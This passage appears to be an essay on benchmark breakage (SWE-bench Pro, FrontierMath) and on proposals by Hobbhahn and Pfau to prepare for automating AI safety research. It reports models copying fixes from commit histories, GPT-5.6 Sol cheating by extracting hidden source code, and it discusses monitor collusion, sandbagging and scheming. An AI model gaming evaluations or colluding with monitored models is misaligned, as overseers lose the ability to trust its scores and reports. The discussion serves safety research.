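OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a newer set from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety also adopted SWE-bench Pro for its public dashboard, expecting a clearer measure of advanced coding ability, according to the center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

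In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. A team of AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public set), while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true number could be larger. An independent audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The estimates are compatible because OpenAI also counted tasks as broken if their tests were too easy to pass.

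The best score on the same tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The later score is suspiciously high, because if 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound ones and none of the others would get only 70%. The leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Lenient tests could explain many of these passes but probably not all, since even the human engineers gave leniency as the main fault in only 9.4% of the set. In other cases the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or already known it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied fixes from a project's commit history, the log of past changes to its code. Answers can leak through an agent's workspace as well as its training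 data.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath had better protection against leaks. Expert mathematicians wrote new problems for it, and Epoch published only 12 of the original 350. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and the scorer checks that answer automatically. The 50 hardest problems make up Tier 4, which Epoch describes as research-level mathematics.

The problems could still have leaked through OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. Only Epoch AI has the other 20. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't. A leak would have produced the opposite pattern, although with so few problems the difference could easily be chance.

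The errors were a bigger problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the flags, Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the set. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the team corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Tier 4 accounted for 19 of these and shrank from 50 problems to 43. Epoch AI described the errors as "small but critical" in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A single mistake in a stored answer makes the scorer reject every correct solution to that problem.

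Tier 4 scores rose very quickly after July 2025.

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini, July 2025 | Original | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

The first figure comes from Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, the second from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and the last from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, and the corrections must account for part of the jump from 38% to 88%. But they can't explain most of the rise since 2025. o4-mini's score of 6.3% means it solved three of the 48 unpublished problems. Even if it had also solved all 19 that Epoch later corrected or removed, it would have solved fewer than half of the 48.

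Astra's 97.6% is 40 of the 41 unpublished problems in the corrected set. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported on 12 September that Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch considered the tier saturated, meaning it was no longer useful for distinguishing the best models.

### What can be repaired

Checked problems can lose value because the checks were wrong, the answers leaked or models now solve them all. Wrong checks are the easiest to repair. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes faults that Epoch found in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One fault was in the scorer, so the team only had to re-score the stored answers. The other was in the problem's wording, so the team had to give the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10%. Either repair takes little work once someone has found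 the fault.

Finding the faults takes most of the work. OpenAI's two audits needed more than 2,200 reviews by engineers. Epoch's review and the SWE-bench Pro audit both show that AI is reducing this work, so a defender of preparation could say that future models will maintain the data that people prepare now. I think that's partly right, but the data count as verified only if the check is independent of the model that will use them. If a model and its checker make the same mistake, the mistake may stay in the answer key. Auditing only the problems that models fail has a similar weakness, because it misses problems that give full marks to a wrong answer.

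A leak is harder to repair, since the developers of a test can't remove its answers from a model that has learned them. They have to write new problems, keep them private and replace them from time to time. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, a test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, because it worried that models had seen the older vulnerabilities in training. Astra scored 100% on the existing test and 39% on a version built from vulnerabilities from the previous three months, while GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new vulnerabilities may be harder, so leaks may not explain the whole difference, but the old scores were a poor guide to performance on new vulnerabilities.

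Secrecy also meant that few people could check FrontierMath's unpublished problems, which may be one reason so many errors remained until 2026. But publishing a benchmark doesn't guarantee that people will find its errors, since SWE-bench Verified was public and its faulty tests remained for 18 months.

Once models can solve every problem in a test, repairs can't help, and the developers need harder problems. In mathematics, they are running out of ones that people can answer. Epoch's next test, released on 1 September 2026, has 68 unsolved questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reports that Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem and that the other four models scored zero.

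This design needs no stored solutions, so at the start there were none that could leak or be wrong. But somebody still had to translate each question into Lean correctly, and once a proof is public, later models can learn it. Choosing the questions also took expert judgement. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who specialises in these problems, selected them from 652 open ones for their difficulty and interest, and Epoch AI acknowledges in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* that such choices are highly subjective.

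### Does correction show that maintenance works?

Defenders of preparation can point out that Epoch kept most of FrontierMath usable. Epoch corrected more than ten times as many problems as it removed, and the models' rankings stayed similar. The Protein Data Bank also improved its checks long after it opened. On this view, the 42% figure is a reason to budget for maintaining datasets after publication.

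That's a good answer to the errors, but it doesn't help with saturation. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 on the day it came out, which left little to measure even then and almost nothing three months later. Better models had also made the errors matter more. When the best model could solve only about 6% of the problems, wrong answer keys for many of the others hardly affected its score. Once models could solve most of the sound problems, the faulty ones accounted for a large share of the failures.

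A protein structure is useful as long as it is accurate, but a test problem must also be difficult for the model and unfamiliar to it. Accuracy does not keep a problem difficult or unfamiliar. FrontierMath's corrected answers will stay correct, but researchers can no longer use them to tell which of the leading models is better at mathematics. The defenders' claim about verified data is therefore much stronger for records that researchers consult or train models on than for tests.

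Even so, SWE-bench Verified may have been worth the work, because 18 months of use was long enough to show large improvements in models and their harnesses. By July 2025, according to the SWE-bench site, an agent of 100 lines of Python had solved 65% of the tasks, about twice GPT-4o's score in the best harness a year earlier. The newer agent presumably used a better model, so the two scores don't isolate the effect of the harness, but they fit the finding that strong models can do well with simple harnesses.

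Some of what people built for the benchmark also stayed useful after its scores lost their value. The project had packaged its scoring software in containers so that anyone could run each task's tests in the same environment, and it later released several new benchmarks, as well as tools for training coding agents. SWE-bench Pro reused the method of judging an edit by hidden tests. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, the engineers looked for the same two faults that the 93 developers had rated in 2024, vague descriptions and overly strict tests.

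A team can also use the old problems to check whether a change to its harness broke anything, by running the same model on them before and after the change. Leaked answers matter less here because they help the model in both runs, but if the model always gets full marks, the check will catch only serious faults. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found several declines in Qwen Code that this kind of check might have caught.

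### Tests built on networks with known mechanisms

Interpretability tests can fail in the same three ways. Suppose researchers build a small network in which one attention head finds the repeated name and another copies the remaining one, and ask agents to work out what each head does. If agents solve every network like this, the researchers can build larger ones. This should take less work than writing research-level mathematics problems, because the builders choose the answer before they make the problem. But the networks may still be much simpler than ones that develop through ordinary training, so a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent can explain GPT-2 Small.

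Training new networks for each round, as in CASP, would deal with most leaks. Researchers would also have to keep the construction code out of the agent's workspace, or it could read the answer there, as some models did in SWE-bench Pro's commit histories.

Wrong checks are probably the greatest danger. The network may have learned a second, unintended way to produce the right name, and an agent that reported it would lose marks for a correct answer. The builders can look for this by switching off the intended heads and seeing whether the network still produces the name. The answer key may also be too strict about wording, like the test that demanded a function called get_annotation. The builders could instead score descriptions as OpenAI's 2023 neuron study did, by how well a second model can use them to predict what the network will do. Here, the second model would predict what happens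 when someone replaces a head's output.

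## Two proposals to prepare for AI researchers despite the objection

Two proposals from 2025 accept much of the bitter-lesson objection but still recommend preparing for AI researchers. Marius Hobbhahn predicted that this preparation would be "bitter-lessoned", but he still thinks it is worth doing if it lets people use each new model for safety work sooner. Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, wants people to prepare a set of tasks and a way to score them, and to leave the choice of interpretability method to AI.

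### A head start for each new model

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn (2025) expects AI systems that match the best human safety researchers to bypass almost all of the preparation. But weaker systems will arrive first, and he wants people to be ready for them. He aims for a head start of at least a few months or years, so that researchers can use each model as soon as they have it to make its successor safer.

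He thinks a period of three months to three years might largely determine whether AI is the best or the worst technology people have built, and preparation would free up time for decisions during that period. AI will also speed up some kinds of work much less than others. It can write code quickly, but it can't do much to speed up improvements to physical security, changes in a company's habits or negotiations over who gets computing power. If researchers wait for a model that can do everything, they lose the safety work that earlier models could have done, which leaves the later model less safe.

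Hobbhahn distinguishes two kinds of automation. In pipeline automation, people design a procedure and AI carries it out with small adaptations. In research automation, AI also takes over more and more of the thinking about what to try. In 2025 he believed AI could already run many safety pipelines, but he was much more sceptical that it could do the research itself.

His interpretability pipelines include labelling each feature according to the inputs that activate it, combining features into circuits by a fixed recipe, and checking the quality of the labels. To check the label "first names", for example, a model could look for texts without first names that activate the feature and for first names that don't. All of these pipelines start with conceptual work, and the rest is repetition.

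The research examples get harder. An agent could try several activation functions in a sparse autoencoder, which mostly requires running experiments. It could invent a new way to label features and compare it rigorously with the old one. Or it could develop a completely new approach to interpretability, which Hobbhahn expects to be much harder to automate than a typical project to make AI more capable. Researchers have struggled for about five years with how to evaluate a new approach, so he thinks the best preparation is to clarify how to do that.

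His pipelines are the part of the plan most vulnerable to the objection, because they copy steps that people already follow. A commenter on *Beliefs and disagreements about automating alignment* doubts that most of the value lies in such copying. The commenter argues that a thermometer is much more useful than a machine that imitates a person touching things and describing how hot they feel, because the thermometer measures a robust pattern that somebody noticed in the world. Labelling features in words may turn out to be limited in the same way as that machine, and some of the trained explainers described earlier already skip the labelling.

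### Pipelines that accept any new model

Hobbhahn's ideal is a pipeline that improves on the day a new model comes out, as the code editor Cursor does. His example is trusted monitoring, in which a model that people have reason to trust checks another model's actions. Before the new model arrives, the team prepares tests of whether the new model would collude with the model it monitors, a way to detect sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), and other tests for serious misalignment. The team also prepares the procedures the new model will run, such as an automated search for attacks. When the model arrives, the team runs the tests and, if the model passes, starts using it immediately.

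The experiments with harnesses suggest that some pipelines will be easier to reuse with new models than others. A pipeline that prescribes every step may need rewriting when its builders want to plug in a new model. An interpretability pipeline would be easier to reuse if it gave the model access to activations, a budget and a set of networks with known mechanisms, and let it choose its own experiments.

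Hobbhahn also wants people to prepare metrics, because once experiments become easy to run, researchers will have to choose among thousands of AI-written proposals without time to understand each one. Some of the AI systems may also try to manipulate the selection. He recommends using many indicators and setting aside resources to work out how a model might be cheating. Wen and colleagues also conclude that evaluation is becoming the main bottleneck. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post suggests treating a metric like published software, with numbered versions, a public log of changes and a private part of the test to reveal gaming.

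Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, points out that people can evaluate either a piece of research or the process that produced it, and that most real evaluation does both. For an agent's account of an attention head, this would mean testing the account on new prompts and checking how the agent arrived at it. Tan adds that nobody yet knows how to evaluate an agent whose job is to evaluate research. Human reviewers don't always agree on what it means for a finding to generalise, so their verdicts are an imperfect standard for judging the agent's.

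The case for writing project descriptions in advance is more doubtful. Hobbhahn suggests that in fields that automation will strongly affect, researchers might spend a meaningful amount of their time writing proposals for AI to carry out, especially for projects that many agents can work on in parallel. Anthropic's later experiments give this little support, since its agents did not clearly benefit from detailed ideas supplied in advance.

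But those agents already had a precise question and a score. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect* (Africa, 2026) argues that the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague concerns into precise, tractable questions and deciding which of them matter. It also argues that AI is unlikely to replace human judgement in this work within 18 months. If that's right, a useful project description would state the question and what would count as an answer, and leave out the steps.

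One part of Hobbhahn's plan is close to Sutton's own advice. He asks which safety method could use $1 billion of computation and predictably produce more safety. To find candidates, he imagines a $2.5 million grant, with $1 million for salaries, $1.1 million for experiments and $400,000 for a final series of runs. Each run would cost about twice as much as the one before, ending at $200,000. If the method improved predictably along the series, the funder would pay for larger runs. Otherwise, the team would shut down or try something else on a similar budget.

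### When a short-lived tool pays for itself

A simple calculation shows when a head start is worth its cost. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a tool would save a team *b* hours a month if it were ready today, and that better models halve this saving every *h* months. After *t* months the monthly saving is b · 2^(−t/h). If the tool takes *d* months to build, the total it ever saves is the sum from month *d* onwards:

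total = ∫ b · 2^(−t/h) dt from d to ∞ = (b · h / ln 2) · 2^(−d/h)

The first factor is the time the tool would save if it were ready immediately, and the second is the share of that saving that remains after the wait. If the tool saves 40 hours a month, the totals are as follows.

| Saving halves every | Time to build | Teams using it | Total hours saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 2 months | 1 | about 163 |
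| 24 months | 2 months | 1 | about 1,307 |
| 4 months | 2 months | 20 | about 3,260 |
| 4 months | 24 months | 1 | about 4 |

If one person builds the tool full time for two months, the work takes about 320 hours, almost twice as many as the tool in the first row saves. The tool would save as much time as it took to build if its value took about seven months to halve, or if a second team used it. Sharing can therefore justify building a tool that loses value quickly, provided the other teams can use it without much extra work.

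The last row is included because a commenter on Hobbhahn's post, who was raising money for an organisation to automate safety research, estimated that setting up all the infrastructure could take over two years. After two years, a tool whose value halves every four months retains 1/64 of its original value. A project that long makes sense only if most of what it builds loses value slowly, or if it releases usable parts along the way.

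Upkeep makes short-lived tools less worthwhile. If the tool in the first row needs ten hours of maintenance a month, it stops being worth maintaining after the eighth month, and its net saving is only about 46 hours. It matters less whether a tool loses its usefulness gradually or all at once. A tool that saved 40 hours a month from the second month to the sixth and then became useless would save 160 hours, almost the same as the tool in the first row.

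Nobody has measured *h* for interpretability tools, and it may be getting shorter. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If tools also aged twice as fast, the 163 hours would fall to about 58 and the 1,307 to about 617. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

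Some assets become more useful as models improve, as the Protein Data Bank did. If the saving doubles every *g* months instead of halving, the total grows without limit, so one has to choose a final month *T*:

total = (b · g / ln 2) · (2^(T/g) − 2^(d/g))

With the same initial saving of 40 hours a month and two months of building, an asset whose saving doubles every 12 months saves about 1,990 hours in the first two years. The total is 880 hours if the saving stays constant and about 160 if it halves every four months. Taking four months to build the asset instead of two lowers the total by 5% when the saving doubles, compared with about 30% when it halves. A team should therefore build short-lived tools quickly or not at all, but it can spend extra time checking records that it expects to become more valuable.

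The formula counts every hour equally, but Hobbhahn's argument depends on some hours mattering more than others. If a few months matter far more than the rest, saving 163 hours in those months could matter more than the 320 hours the work took earlier. That reasoning could justify almost any tool, though, so anyone who relies on it should say which months they mean and what the tool would let people do in them.

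### Pfau's tasks and reward

Pfau (2025), in *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, would prepare much less. He defines interpretability broadly, as any method that uses a model's internals and does better than studying its behaviour alone. If people can score how useful such a method is, he argues, AI systems can search for better methods without anyone prescribing circuits, features or a particular order of experiments. The proposal works like this:

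1. People choose a target model and about 25 tasks, which they divide into training, validation and test sets.
2. A research agent uses the training tasks to develop an interpretability method, in the form of code.
3. The method processes the target model's weights and activations once and stores the result. This could be a set of circuits, a sparse autoencoder or something new. The computation in this step doesn't count against the method.
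4. A second agent attempts the validation tasks without the method. The system records how well it does and how much computation it uses.
5. The second agent attempts the same tasks again, this time with the method and the stored result.
6. The research agent receives a reward for any improvement in accuracy and any saving in computation, averaged over the tasks.
7. The system keeps the best method so far, trains the research agent on its reward and repeats the process.

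In simplified notation, the reward is

R = (1/n) · Σₜ Rₜ(aₜ′ − aₜ, cₜ − cₜ′)

where *n* is the number of validation tasks. For each task *t*, *a* is accuracy and *c* is computation, and the marks show the values with the method. The function Rₜ decides how much accuracy is worth how much computation.

The reward includes computation because the second agent could probably solve most of these tasks by brute force. In one of Pfau's tasks, the agent must work out how much each of several worked examples in a prompt contributes to the model's score. The exact answer, called a Shapley value, is the average difference an example makes across every order in which the examples could be added. With ten examples, brute force means testing 1,024 combinations. A method that could read the answer from the network's internals would avoid nearly all of that computation.

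Researchers need to run the brute-force calculation only once, because they can use the stored answers to score every method. If they moved on to another target model, they could no longer use those answers, but they could reuse the task and the code that calculates the answers.

In other tasks, the research agent has to work out which new training examples would improve the model most, how well it could perform with the best possible prompt, or at which word its confidence in its final answer first passes 90%. Pfau also suggests a game in which one team makes a model underperform in certain situations and another uses the model's internals to restore its performance. He rules out tasks judged by another model, since the agent would eventually learn the judge's biases instead of learning about the network.

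The research agent never sees the validation tasks, so a method tailored to one task should do badly. For example, a linear probe for a single property would rarely help with the other tasks. But the agent's reward comes from those tasks, and over many rounds it can learn which methods score well on them, so the final test set is essential. Unlimited scoring attempts made the same kind of learning possible on Wen and colleagues' test set.

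Pfau considers an alternative, based on work by the Alignment Research Center, that would score an explanation by its length and by how much of the network's behaviour it left surprising. This score would let researchers compare very different methods fairly. He prefers held-out tasks because they don't depend on a theoretical breakthrough, though he accepts that one may be necessary.

This kind of preparation is consistent with Sutton's essay, because the tasks and the reward are like the rules of chess, not the hand-made features of a chess program. An AI could compete for the reward even if it read a network's weights directly, without using attention patterns or patching.

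### The forecast for 2027 to 2030

Pfau estimated that AI would be able to take over open-ended interpretability research, including inventing new approaches, between 2027 and 2030. He gave that range a 66% chance. The estimate assumes that the research requires AI to complete tasks of 40 to 1,000 hours, and that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 100 to 250 days.

The second assumption comes from METR's work on time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In its revised figures, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released shortly before Pfau's post, at one hour. Reaching 40 hours from one hour takes about 5.3 doublings, and reaching 1,000 hours takes about ten. At 100 days per doubling, AI would reach 40 hours in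 September 2026 and 1,000 hours in December 2027. At 250 days per doubling, it would reach them in late 2028 and early 2032, respectively. Pfau's range covers the middle of these dates.

Progress on METR's tasks has so far matched his fastest assumption. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least four doublings in a little over a year. If the horizon kept doubling every four months from there, it would pass 40 hours within half a year and 1,000 hours in 2028.

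But METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had, and Pfau's range starts at 40 hours. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result also depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. An agent working for Pfau's reward would have similar opportunities to cheat.

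METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. This is evidence against the hope that AI will soon write Pfau's 25 tasks in addition to solving them.

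Results on real research work are also much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do, and that the gap is growing. He finds that from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's results had predicted.

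OpenAI's figures are less discouraging at lower success rates. In October, its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. If the two sets of tasks were comparable, the length of task that agents complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months, which is within Pfau's range. If the 50% horizon on this work was three hours in October 2026 and doubles every four to seven months, it would reach 40 hours during 2028 and 1,000 hours between mid-2029 and late 2031. Even a much lower starting point would therefore delay the forecast by only a year or two, as long as the growth continues.

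The figure of 40 to 1,000 hours is a guess, because Pfau says it is hard to convert the time researchers spend on a paper into a task length. If the researchers could have done parts of the work in parallel, only the longest unbroken part should count, and the requirement would be lower. A good score to optimize might lower it further, because agents could then make progress through many short attempts. Anthropic's agents spent five days improving a single score in April 2026, so a team could probably try Pfau's protocol well before any model could finish a 1,000-hour project unaided.

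### Outcomes that people could not use

Even if the search finds methods far better than any that people have developed, people might still not understand the network any better. Pfau gave these credences for where progress would level off for a year after the first success.

| Outcome | Credence |
| --- | --- |
| A full translation of the network into concepts that match people's | 5% |
| General structures, somewhat like circuits or features, that explain much of the network's performance | 35% |
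| A collection of separate networks for different tasks, with no common level of explanation | 25% |
| Methods that only optimise inputs and outputs beat interpretability on every task | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

The third and fourth outcomes, with a combined credence of 40%, would give human researchers little or no systematic insight into the network. They could still be useful for safety, for instance by predicting how a model will behave or helping a system replace a suspicious output. Pfau thinks a penalty on the length of the stored result, or a measure like the Alignment Research Center's, might prevent both.

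A commenter from the research organisation Timaeus made the related objection that the process might automate research into something other than interpretability, since the stored result doesn't have to make sense to a person. Pfau agreed that the result might not count as interpretability in the current sense, but replied that it would still come from the network's internals and that the second agent would have to be able to use it without being trained on it. The latter requirement rules out some opaque results, but a language model may be able to use a format that no person could follow. People who want explanations they can read have to reward readability too, and another commenter pointed out that what counts as comprehensible is partly subjective.

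The Timaeus commenter also noticed that only the first agent learns. If the second stays fixed, it might be too weak to use a new kind of result, and the system would reject a good method. Pfau answered that the second agent receives the method's code as well as the stored result, and that it should also have limited access to the target model. His two agents stand for a researcher who develops methods and another who applies them. This division is copied from how people do research, so the objection applies to it too, although the second agent would be easy to replace with a newer model.

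### Choosing tasks also builds in assumptions

Someone who accepts the bitter lesson could say that Pfau has only moved human knowledge from the method into the tasks. People still decide which predictions matter and how to weigh accuracy against computation. Suppose one method raises accuracy by five points and saves 60 units of computation, while another lowers accuracy by five points and saves 90. If each unit saved is worth 0.1 points, the first method scores 11 and the second scores 4. If each is worth 0.5 points, the first scores 35 and the second scores 40. Pfau acknowledges that the reward may work only with precise tuning, which could require too many resources.

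He argues that not every task has to be good. A task that interpretability can't help with only slows the search, and the system can automatically drop tasks whose answers it can't check. If the tasks are varied enough, a method that does well on unseen ones should reflect something real about the network. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about a few bad tasks, but errors in the stored answers could do more harm, as they did in FrontierMath.

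Pfau's proposal is limited to tasks that people can write. Each task must concern the relation between a model's inputs and outputs and have an answer that a program can check. Pfau expects the resulting methods to help distinguish deliberate underperformance from ordinary failure, because the structures involved probably overlap with those that determine what a model can do. He is much less hopeful about detecting a model that schemes towards a long-term goal. If the goal extends over texts ten times longer than any in the tasks, nothing in the tasks would have required the methods to represent it.

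He has the same concern about searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. Recognising misbehaviour usually requires a judge, and a long enough search would find inputs that fool the judge. Pfau limited his 2025 argument to research that people can verify automatically. He also co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the 2026 paper on research that people can't verify that way.

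I think the objection is right that the tasks contain human assumptions, but more capable AI wouldn't make those assumptions unnecessary. A better model could find a faster way to calculate Shapley values and might propose tasks that nobody had considered, but people would still have to decide whether predicting those values is what they want from interpretability. They can at least revise a task that turns out to reward the wrong thing without discarding the rest of the system.
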